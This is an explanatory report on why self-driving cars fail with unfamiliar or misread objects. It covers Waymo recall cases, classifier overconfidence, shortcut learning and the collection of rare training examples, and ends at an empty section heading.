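On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision: the pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; the perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object"; the pole was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

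Waymo did not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would brake for every plastic bag. The system detected the pole but gave it too low a damage score. The map also lacked a hard road edge, which would have kept the car away from the pole despite that error. Waymo fixed both problems by updating the software and adding hard road edges to the map near such poles.

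Collisions with gates and chains are harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the defect to "the manner in which the object was detected" or "how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". That wording covers almost every step from sensing to braking. A chain across a driveway is thin enough that few lidar pulses might hit it, so some of the chain collisions may have been detection failures. A large gate should be easier to detect, so a wrong response is more plausible there. The report doesn't identify which collisions were detection failures and which were wrong responses.

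NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with these barriers between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's engineers had identified the problem before NHTSA opened its investigation, so by then the barriers were no longer an unforeseen case, but the cars still hit them. Waymo installed the main software fix from 7 November to 26 December 2024, and it is unclear from the report whether the car in the last collision already had it. Waymo claimed only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

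### Floods and construction zones in 2026

Unlike the system in Koopman's example of the flooded road, which has no basis for a response, the Waymo car that drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026 had some basis. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio during extreme weather, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The empty car detected water that it might not be able to cross, then continued at a lower speed.

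NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the defect in Waymo's words: on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, so the software may have lacked a confident estimate of the water's depth. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA told the company in a letter that it still had to describe a final remedy.

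Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June after some drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in April. Waymo wrote that they "did not recognize" the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo wrote that these cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", "failing to recognize the construction zone", or both.

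More training examples of cones and closure signs might correct a failure to recognise the zone. But if a car recognises the cones and treats some other hazard as more urgent, it may move into the closed lane to avoid that hazard, and better detection of the cones would not change that decision. Waymo's new software addresses both possible causes by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it may be inside a zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

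In November, Waymo recalled its cars again because, under unusual circumstances, they might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

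One car also tried to pass a rolling roadblock, which Hogan describes as a police car zigzagging slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. The car could have detected the police vehicle but had no rule for what its movement meant. None of these accounts identifies the stage that failed. When Waymo announced the recall, it was still working on a remedy and had stopped all freeway trips in the US after California banned its cars from the state's freeways.

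### The fireworks and the hidden officer

The fireworks case has the least evidence. At least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and one caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's summary of a New York Times report. A passenger said her car smelled as if it were burning before it stalled at the next intersection. The sensors could have missed the fireworks because they are small and low on the road, or they could have detected them and the software could have rated them harmless, as with the pole. Without the logs, we can't tell which happened.

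The second recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes the crash on 8 May 2026 that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

The car detected the officer and responded correctly to the signal, but it stopped following the order to wait once the officer was out of view. The fault was therefore not in recognition or labelling. In the Tempe crash, the software also lost information that was still valid, in that case a pedestrian's path. Waymo's school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), likewise concerned cars that stopped and then set off too early. Waymo finished updating the software for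 hand signals on 6 November.

### Sorting the cases by stage

The table gives the most likely stage for each case.

| Case | Cars recalled | Stage that failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and white trailer, 2016 | None | Not detected | NHTSA closed its investigation without a recall |
| Uber and woman with bicycle, 2018 | None; test fleet | Mislabelled, so motion mispredicted | Keep the object's history; brake without a pause |
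| Cruise and articulated bus, 2023 | 300 | Motion mispredicted | Software update |
| Waymo and towed pickup, 2023 | 444 | Motion mispredicted | Software update |
| Waymo and utility pole, 2024 | 672 | Detected, but rated too low | Software update; road edges added to map |
| Waymo and gates or chains, 2022 to 2024 | 1,212 | Detection or response; unclear which | Software update |
| Waymo and flooded road, April 2026 | 3,791 | Detected, but response too weak | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
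| Waymo and freeway construction, April and May 2026 | 3,871 | Not recognised, given too low a priority, or both | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed |
| Waymo and officer's signal, May 2026 | 4,488 | Understood, then not retained | Software update |
| Waymo and fireworks, July 2026 | None reported | Unknown | None reported |
| Waymo and closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | 4,488 | Unknown | Pending; freeway trips suspended |

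In six of the eleven cases, the car had detected what it then failed to deal with: the bicycle, the bus, the pickup, the pole, the flood and the officer. News reports can obscure this. Geo News, for example, says that the cars in all the construction incidents "did not recognise" ramp closure signs, although Waymo wrote this only about the six Phoenix incidents.

The stages partly overlap. Waymo's perception system produced the pole's damage score, so an engineer could reasonably call the mistaken score a perception error even though the car had detected the pole. In Tempe, the unstable label caused the wrong prediction, but either a more stable label or a better rule for predicting movement might alone have prevented it.

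Few of the objects were rare in themselves. Poles, gates, construction cones and people crossing the road are common, and fireworks are predictable on the Fourth of July. More often, the object was in an unusual position, like a pole inside the roadway, or in an unusual combination, like a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The towed pickup is the clearest exception, since a developer could hardly have been expected to have an example of it beforehand.

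## Why an unfamiliar object gets a confident wrong label

The cars that displayed the moon or a flag as a traffic light failed at an earlier stage than many of those that hit obstacles. The detector mislabelled a patch of the image, with enough confidence for the software to show the label to the driver. The confidence matters as much as the label, because a planner can respond cautiously to a low-confidence green light but has no basis for doing so when the confidence is high.

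### The closed list of labels

The part of a detector that assigns labels is a classifier. It computes a score for each label on its list, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If label $k$ has the score $s_k$ and the list has $K$ labels, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels always add up to 1, even when none of the labels fits the object.

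Suppose a detector has four labels, and a green balloon above an intersection gets invented scores of 6 for green light, 1 for red light, 1.5 for yellow light and 3 for background. To turn these scores into probabilities, the detector takes their exponentials, which are about 403.4, 2.7, 4.5 and 20.1, and divides each by their sum, 430.7. Green light gets about 94% and background about 5%. The 94% means only that "green light" fits much better than the other three labels. It doesn't measure how likely the object is to be a balloon, because the detector has no balloon label.

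Softmax probabilities also depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't reflect how well the best label fits in absolute terms. Lowering all four scores by 10 would leave the probabilities unchanged. Low scores for every label would be a useful sign that the object is none of them, but softmax removes it when converting scores to probabilities.

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes how a network with a fixed list of labels has to choose one of them even for an unfamiliar object, and often does so with high confidence. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows earlier detectors labelling a goat as a cow, and a giraffe as a cow, sheep, dog or horse. These pictures were chosen to show the advantages of a new method, so they don't show how common the error is.

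A "background" label gives only limited help. The network learns it from things in its training images that are not on its list of labels, and *Dropout Sampling* argues that such examples cannot teach it to reject kinds of object it has never seen. The network will label a balloon as background only if the balloon looks more like the backgrounds in those images than like the lights.

Instead of softmax, some detectors compute a separate probability for each label from its score, usually with the formula $1/(1+e^{-s_k})$. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the detector can reject every label. With the lowered scores, green light would get only about 2%, but the balloon's original green-light score of 6 would give 99.8%. The formula can't correct a score that is too high. If no training image contained something round, green and bright that wasn't a traffic light, nothing in training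 would have lowered the score for such an object.

### Colour and shape as shortcuts

A network can base its scores on any feature that separates the training examples. Colour, roundness and brightness probably separate most traffic lights from most backgrounds, because few other things along a road are small, round, bright and green. A network that used only these features could do well without learning that a light has a dark housing, hangs from a pole or wire and usually has unlit lamps next to the lit one.

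Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut because it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when position no longer gave the answer.

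The network could not have learned from the training images which rule its designers wanted, because shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each have sorted the images correctly. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its type. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way.

Networks that classify photographs also take shortcuts. They may fail to recognise a cow on a beach because the cows in their training images stood on grass. They may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks labelled it an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues argue that making a data set many times larger does not by itself remove such shortcuts, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections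 too.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a shortcut either. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and that part has the same patterns as the rest. If the test data contains no balloons, a network that detects housings and a network that detects coloured discs can get the same result.

Using the surroundings as evidence might not help, because a balloon on a wire above an intersection is where a traffic light would be. Schmidt and colleagues note that a known object in an unusual place can act like an unknown object for a model that relies on location, but poses no special difficulty for one that doesn't. A network that learned to recognize balloons from images of car dealerships might therefore still mislabel one above an intersection.

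The moon case fits this explanation well. The moon was low, round, bright and yellow, and it lacked only the features that a shortcut would ignore, such as a housing and a pole. The round red and orange letters on the Coop flags also fit. The purple street lamps fit less well, because software that relied mainly on colour should not have shown them as green. Perhaps brightness and height mattered more, or the camera recorded a different colour from the one the owner saw.

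All of this is inference, because none of the reports examines Tesla's network. One could test it by erasing the housing and pole from pictures of real traffic lights and checking whether the label changes. Explanations of unexpected braking deserve similar caution. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, calls the cause of this "phantom braking" a mystery, even though the agency had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models by May 2022.

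### Why the unfamiliar features count for little

The balloon also has features that no traffic light has, such as a knot and a string, but these may hardly affect the label. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) summarises Dietterich and Guyer's "familiarity hypothesis" as the idea that networks recognise unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, and much less by the presence of new ones. If so, an object with enough familiar features would pass as known even if it also had unfamiliar ones.

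*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* supports this with a test on handwritten digits. Characters from other alphabets, which share many strokes with digits, were harder to recognise as unknown than images of noise. By the same reasoning, a balloon with the same colour and outline as a green lamp should be harder to recognise as unknown than a mattress.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training discards information that could separate known objects from unknown ones, because it gives small weights to features that don't help to tell the listed classes apart. A string doesn't help to tell a red light from a green one, so even if an early layer responds to it, the response may be almost gone by the time the network computes its scores. Rabinowitz and colleagues recognised unknown objects better when they used the features from both before and after this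 weakening than when they used either alone. That supports their explanation, though the method could work for another reason.

### High confidence far from the training data

One might still hope that a network would have low confidence in anything very unlike its training images. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network does the opposite. A ReLU is a simple unit that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The theorem states that for almost any input $x$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, there are a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a label $k$ such that

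$$p_k(\alpha x) \geq 1-\epsilon.$$

In other words, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some label.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves outward along a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. Wider gaps raise the probability of the top label. Doubling all four of the balloon's invented scores, for example, raises the probability of green light from 94% to 99.7%, and tripling them raises it to 99.99%, which is above even the strict limit of 0.999 in the earlier example.

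The theorem assumes that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. It covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but not the attention layers in many newer models. The maximum brightness of pixels is a more serious limit, because it means nobody can multiply an image by an arbitrarily large number. Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images.

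They therefore also measured confidence on valid images. The table gives the average confidence of four normally trained networks in their highest-scoring label. If an image gave a network no reason to favor any label, its confidence should be 10% with ten labels and 1% with a hundred.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of other kinds | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (10 labels) | 99% | 49% to 82% | 46% |
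| House numbers (10 labels) | 98% | 72% to 73% | 72% |
| Photographs of 10 kinds of object | 95% | 74% to 80% | 83% |
| Photographs of 100 kinds of object | 75% | 53% to 59% | 61% |

A network's confidence falls on unfamiliar images, so it helps somewhat in identifying them, but it stays far above the level of a guess. The third network was 80% confident on average when it labelled pictures of house numbers as one of its ten kinds of object.

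A simple remedy, ignoring labels below a certain confidence, prevents only some of these errors. For the third network, a limit low enough to accept 95% of familiar images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. For the network trained on digits, a similar limit accepted almost no photographs but 37% of the handwritten letters. The remedy thus works best on objects that look nothing like the training images and worst on lookalikes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) likewise found that such a limit helps somewhat but does not solve the problem.

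Training the third network to have low confidence in noise had a similar weakness. When Hein and colleagues did this, the network's confidence in noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible value, but its confidence in photographs from the hundred-label set stayed at 76%.

These networks classified small images unrelated to driving, so the percentages don't carry over to cars. Koopman does describe machine learning in self-driving cars as tending to be overconfident in edge cases too. The theorem only partly explains the labels given to the balloon and the moon. Both resemble real lights, so they may not be far from the training data, and shortcuts explain their labels better. The measurements matter more for the planner, which cannot rely on a strange object getting a low confidence value.

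### Objects learned as background

A detector can also fail to report an unfamiliar object at all. In training, it learns to draw boxes around the objects on its list and ignore everything else. If a training image contains an unlabelled mattress, the detector learns to treat the mattress as background, like the road or the sky. Adding more images like this can make the problem worse unless someone labels the mattresses.

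In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured both errors by showing detectors objects outside the classes they were trained to recognize. One detector, trained on the driving data set BDD100k, drew no box in 59% of the images from one general photo collection and 45% from another. The same type of detector, trained on twenty everyday classes that include animals and furniture, drew no box in 27% and 36% of the images. Most of these photographs were not road scenes, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often a car would miss something on the road.

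When an unknown object resembled a listed class, as a zebra resembles a horse, the detectors were more likely to locate it but also more likely to mislabel it. They mostly missed objects that resembled nothing on the list. Methods for recognising unknown objects correctly identified about 14% of those that resembled a listed class, and only 3% to 9% of the least similar ones.

Part of this contrast may have a cause other than resemblance, because the two groups of objects were tested on different detectors. The least similar objects were tested on detectors trained on driving data, and the others on detectors trained on everyday classes. But the detectors trained on everyday classes also located less similar unknown objects less often, which supports the general pattern.

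On this evidence, a camera-based detector would be more likely to mislabel a balloon that looks like a traffic light, and more likely to miss a strange piece of debris. Developers could make it report more objects by lowering the confidence threshold for drawing a box, at the risk of more false positives. Adding a label for unknown objects isn't enough. Uber's software had such a label, "other", and still wrongly predicted how the woman in Tempe would move.

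An object can get the wrong label even when its class is already on the list. For example, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones, where such clothing is common. Koopman describes the mistake as treating anything yellow as a road sign. If so, the system used colour as a shortcut, and one mistake produced both a false positive (the sign) and a false negative (the person).

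Koopman mentions the finding only briefly, without naming the system or giving a count, and his use of "apparently" indicates that he inferred the cause. The finding still matters because the people affected include road workers, who wear yellow so that drivers will notice them. It also shows the limits of adding more labels, since the system presumably had a label for people already but lacked examples of people dressed in yellow.

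### Why more frames may not help

A car's camera takes many images per second, so the software can correct a mistake by using more frames when the errors in different frames are independent. If a detector is wrong in 20% of frames, at random, a majority vote over 5 frames is wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote over 15 frames about 0.4% of the time. But if the detector mislabels one object in five and does so in every frame, the vote is wrong for one object in five, however many frames it includes.

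A balloon on a wire is closer to the second case, because a network that receives nearly the same image again usually gives nearly the same output. The T-shirt and the billboard also caused lasting errors.

Smoothing can even increase confidence in a consistent error. In the Toronto car's colour filter, described earlier, three wrong frames cut the probability of red from 95% to 48%. After ten, it would be below 2%, and the filter would put green at about 98%, although no single frame had put it above 70%. This happens because the filter treats each frame as new evidence, even though all ten repeat the same mistake. At 54 frames per second, ten frames take less than a fifth of a second.

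A car's movement can help its software tell objects apart. As the car drives from 50 metres to 25 metres away from a traffic light, the light doubles in apparent size, while the moon stays the same. Software that checked for this change could rule out the moon as a traffic light within a second or so at highway speed. The check would be less useful for a balloon, which grows in the image just as a real light at the same distance does.

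### Size and distance in one image

In a single image, an object's apparent size depends on both its real size and its distance. For a simple camera with focal length $f$, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ has a height in the image of

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}.$$

The image gives $h$, but many combinations of $H$ and $Z$ produce the same value. The moon is about 3,470 kilometres wide and 384,000 kilometres away. A traffic-light lens 30 centimetres wide has the same apparent size from about 33 metres, an ordinary distance for a car approaching a signal. The same is true of the sun, which looks about as large as the moon.

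The software needs another clue to choose among the combinations of size and distance, and it often uses the label itself, as with the Toronto car's unmatched lights. This is circular when the object only looks like a traffic light. The label "traffic light" implies a size, and the size implies a distance. That distance is plausible for a traffic light, but it isn't evidence for the label because it was derived from it.

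Business Insider expects a system to recognise how far away the moon is. To do that, the system would need a measurement that doesn't depend on the label, such as the change in the moon's apparent size as the car moves, or the difference between the views from two cameras set some distance apart.

### Whether large pretrained models make fewer such errors

Newer systems called vision-language models may reduce the problem of the closed list. They are large networks trained on images together with text, and they can describe an object in words instead of choosing from a dozen labels. Their training data probably included many balloons and moons, so they could at least name those objects correctly.

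There is little evidence on lookalikes, however. Montoya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no method designed to use these models for detecting unknown objects, and they left the test to future work. The argument about shortcuts still applies in principle, since large data sets also have regularities, but Geirhos and colleagues made it in 2020, so they did not test current models.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, tested eight vision-language models on Waymo recordings of rare and difficult driving scenes. They trained the models on detailed notes about which objects in a scene mattered and why, then measured how often each model confused red and green lights. After this training, the rate was between 1.3% and 4.4%. Four models also had a rate from before this training, and it fell for all four, from a range of 2.9–4.2% to 1.3–2.9%.

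The largest models were not the most reliable. One with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had the highest error rate, 4.4%, compared with 1.4% for one with 3 billion. But the test used only 456 images, so a difference of one percentage point is fewer than five images. The reference answers for the lights also came from a simple colour rule, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers.

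Missed objects were more common, and even after the training, the models failed to identify 21% to 38% of the objects that human annotators had judged important for the driving decision. Bao and colleagues also warn that such models may rely on which words are likely in their training text instead of on the image. A model could then label a balloon above an intersection a "traffic light" because that phrase would be more likely there.

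These results are for real traffic lights in difficult scenes, with no separate results for objects that only look like lights, so they don't show whether a vision-language model would label the balloon correctly. Speed is also an obstacle to using such a model as tested. The trained models took 4.5 to 7 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 60 metres in 4.5 seconds.

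## The case for collecting more rare examples

If a detector mislabels a balloon because its training images contained no balloons, the obvious remedy is to add some. Supporters of this approach see a car's errors as gaps in its data. In their view, a large fleet will eventually encounter the gaps that matter, and engineers can then fill each one with examples. Scheier (2022), in *Q&A*, interviewed Yushi Wang, an engineer at the data company Scale AI who had worked at Tesla and the robotaxi developer Zoox. Wang summarized the method as "You find one edge case, you stamp it out". He doesn't expect to run out of edge cases. The aim is to build a car that crashes far less often than a human driver, then keep improving it.

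To show why rare failures matter, Wang gives the example of a million cars that stop at 99.9% of red lights. If each car met ten red lights a day, the fleet would run 10,000 daily.

### Tesla's stop signs

The best-known account of the method comes from talks that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave in 2020. He showed how many forms a stop sign can take. Roboflow (2020), which sells tools for managing image data, lists his examples. Some signs were partly hidden, and others were not on posts. Some did not require the driver to stop. Others applied only at certain times, such as a sign on a school bus, on a swinging gate or in a road worker's hand.

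To find such variants, Tesla had its cars send back images of stop signs and likely stop signs. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) puts the collection at about 10,000 images, while *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* mentions tens of thousands of new examples. CleanTechnica gives no before-and-after error rates, so its account doesn't show how well the method worked. Weedman's Tesla braked for the stop sign on the billboard more than a year after Karpathy's first talk. That is only one case, and the software may well have become better at handling the variants Tesla had collected.

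### The collection loop

The data-collection loop starts in the car, where a network can run in "shadow mode", processing camera images without controlling the car while a human drives. The car cannot upload everything it records, so it needs a rule, called a trigger, that selects which moments to upload.

codecompass00, in *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, explains one kind of trigger from a patent by Karpathy. The main network has already turned the image into intermediate features, such as edges and shapes. A small classifier takes these features and computes a score for one particular thing, for example a shopping cart. If the score exceeds a threshold, the car uploads the images. Such a classifier needs few training examples and little computing power, and Tesla can send a new one to its cars within minutes. The car can also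 use a map to decide when to run it, so that a classifier for tunnel exits runs only near tunnels.

A patented design may not be what runs in the cars. But Karpathy said in 2021 that Tesla's fleet was running 221 triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. The newsletter raised the possibility that unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck might become the 222nd.

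Tesla next labelled the clips using human annotators, radar measurements and the output of very large networks that are too slow to run in a car. Engineers then added the labelled clips to the training set, retrained the network and sent it back to the fleet in shadow mode. They also turned the old version's wrong predictions into tests for later versions. Tesla had repeated this loop seven times and had a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects by the time it released the software Karpathy described.

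The tests are necessary because a network that learns new cases can get worse at old ones. Motional runs scenarios from its driving logs in simulation to catch such losses before a release. *Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for rare scenarios at General Motors as essential for creating tests. The test clips need to be different from the training clips. In NVIDIA's description of Tesla's loop, the network goes through the collected clips repeatedly until it makes no mistakes, but that result would show only that it had learned those clips.

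Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page still says that the company's networks learn from scenarios "iteratively sourced from our fleet" and that clips from the fleet go into large test suites. The page may be partly out of date, though. It lists 48 networks, the same number as *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, which describes the software from Karpathy's time at Tesla.

### Finding the right clips

According to Wang, developers have enough data but no good way to find the edge cases in it. Laura Major, Motional's chief executive, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data her fleet collects is helpful, Tech Brew reports.

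Active learning is a family of methods in which the model helps to choose the examples that people label next. A simple version ranks images by how unsure the model is:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $k$. People then label the images with the highest $u$. This saves labour because the model gains little from another image it already labels correctly with high confidence.

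The method works poorly on errors the detector makes with high confidence. The balloon from the earlier example got 94% for "green light", so its $u$ is only 0.06. A real light half hidden by a branch might get 60% and a $u$ of 0.40, so the annotators would receive that image instead of the balloon. To find the balloon, developers need evidence from outside the detector. This could come from a human driver who waits at an intersection while the detector reports a green light, or from a larger network that labels the object differently when it processes the recording later.

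Once someone has one example of a rare case, software can search the driving logs for more. Ho (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes how Motional's search system, Omnitag, does this. Large pretrained networks convert camera images, lidar, audio and other recordings into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar scenes. An engineer starts with a handful of clips, the system proposes others with embeddings close to or far from theirs, and the engineer marks which ones match. The system uses these labels to train a small model, which can tag the whole archive quickly because the embeddings are already stored.

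Motional selected 20,000 clips of rare situations, 105 hours in all, from 10,000 hours of driving for a data set called nuReasoning. Motional says the clips cover work zones, animals crossing the road, unusual behaviour by pedestrians and poor visibility. It does not list objects that only look like traffic lights.

This kind of search works only if an engineer has noticed the problem, the archive contains more examples of it, and the embeddings preserve the relevant detail. If one embedding summarises a whole street, a balloon a few pixels wide may hardly affect it.

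Mobileye wants to automate the detection of failures too. Its system Meteor looks for failures in recorded drives, proposes a cause, searches for similar scenes and checks whether the model fails on those as well. In Mobileye's example, the system finds several missed hazards and proposes that the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. If the model also misses such obstacles in the similar scenes, those scenes become training examples. This is more ambitious than collecting copies of one failure, because a correct diagnosis also covers objects that have not yet caused an error. But Mobileye does not report error rates before and after using Meteor. It also calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient" and excludes "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that will practically never recur.

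### Simulated and generated scenes

When developers have only a few recorded examples of a rare case, they can make more. Mobileye uses a system called Genario to recreate a failure as an artificial scene and then vary the light, the weather, and the shape and position of the obstacle.

Waymo (2026) announced a more general tool, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo's engineers can specify the road layout, the state of the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The model generates both camera images and lidar data. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors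 would have recorded, so Waymo could use one driver's clip of a strange object to test a fleet that has never encountered it.

Waymo says this lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed. An engineer could ask for a green balloon above a red light without waiting for one to appear, but someone would first have to think of that case. The generated data must also resemble what the real sensors would record. This is hard to check for the rarest objects because there are few real recordings to compare with. Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of accuracy.

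One of Waymo's generated examples was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About two months later, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater and drove into it anyway. The incident shows that being able to generate a hazard is not enough to make the car respond properly, but it isn't evidence that training on generated floods fails, because Waymo has not said whether it did so.

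*World Engine* (2026) measured the effects of a related method. It trained a model on recorded drives and identified the recordings in which the model's planned path would have hit something or left the road. It rebuilt these as three-dimensional scenes that a simulated car could drive through freely, and varied how the surrounding traffic behaved. The model then practised in these scenes by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for driving safely, comfortably and without undue delay.

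The table compares the full method with simpler kinds of further training. Each test lasted four seconds and counted as a success if the car neither collided nor left the road. The last column is a score for how far the car got along its route.

| Further training | Success in rare scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Recordings of common scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 |
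| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Simulated driving in rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Simulated driving with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on recordings of rare scenes improved the paths the model planned but not its success rate when it drove. On this evidence, adding the rare clips alone may achieve little, and the gain comes from practising many versions of them. With the synthetic replays, the model crashed less but also made about 30% less progress, so simple measures of success, such as crash rate, can be misleading.

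Huawei then applied the method to a production system trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes by 15.8%. Results in common scenes also improved, so training on rare cases does not necessarily harm ordinary driving. The road test recorded one safety intervention for the old model and none for the new, but it covered only about 200 kilometres, too few to judge either model.

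These experiments used a single round of training. Several rounds tended to make the smaller research model's driving unstable, which is a problem for a method that relies on repetition, although a larger model might be more stable. World Engine also varies how traffic moves rather than what objects look like, so its results are more relevant to a car cutting in than to an unusual object such as a balloon.

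### The balloon in the loop

Suppose a human driver is waiting at a red light in a car whose detector runs in shadow mode. A green balloon hangs on the wire, and the detector reports it as a green light next to the real red ones. The car uploads the clip because it is set to do so whenever the detector reports contradictory lights at one intersection. The mistake puts nobody in danger, because the detector does not control the car.

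An annotator marks the balloon as "not a traffic light", and engineers search the archive for other balloons near intersections. They will probably find few, so they generate more examples at different distances and heights, in different colours, and beside lights that show red, green or nothing. They should also add negative examples of other objects, such as green shop signs, paper lanterns and reflections in windows.

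The new training set also needs more real traffic lights, especially the ones that most resemble balloons. In many American cities, traffic lights hang from wires and sway in the wind. If balloons were the only swaying objects in the data, the detector might learn to ignore anything that sways. Jalopnik raised the same risk about software trained to ignore stop signs on billboards.

After retraining, the invented scores for the balloon might change from 6 to 2 for "green light" and from 3 to 5 for "background". With the other two scores unchanged, the probability of "green light" would fall from 94% to about 5%. The new model should report only the real red lights. It should also detect as many real green and red lights as before, including any that a balloon partly covers. A release test containing only balloons would not show whether the detector had begun to reject real lights.

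### Why varied examples might generalise

Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, compares collecting rare examples to Pokémon, because developers try to collect every case but new ones keep appearing. The strongest reply is that the network doesn't need every case, because enough varied examples may teach it what a traffic light is. CleanTechnica made this argument in 2020, comparing the network to human drivers, who can handle situations they haven't seen before.

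The previous section's explanation of shortcuts suggests how this could work. Suppose that in the original data every green traffic light is green, bright, high above the road and set in a dark housing, and that nothing else has any of these features. Any one feature would then identify the lights, so the network could rely on colour alone. Adding green balloons above the road, which have no housing, makes colour and height unreliable. Adding street lamps and lit shop signs makes brightness unreliable. Only the housing still separates the lights from everything else. A network that relies on it will also reject a green paper lantern, even though the data contains none, so a few kinds of negative example would have protected it against many others.

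A network could also fit the same data by learning to recognise balloons by their shine and shop signs by their lettering, while still treating every other green patch as a light. It would then fail on the lantern. Similarly, if the shapes had appeared in varied positions, the network that sorted stars from moons could not have relied on position, but it could still have used the number of white pixels. Supporters can reply that a separate exception for each object becomes harder to learn as the collection grows, while one rule about housings stays the same. Only tests on kinds of object left out of training can show whether networks actually learn the general rule.

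### Scaling results for driving models

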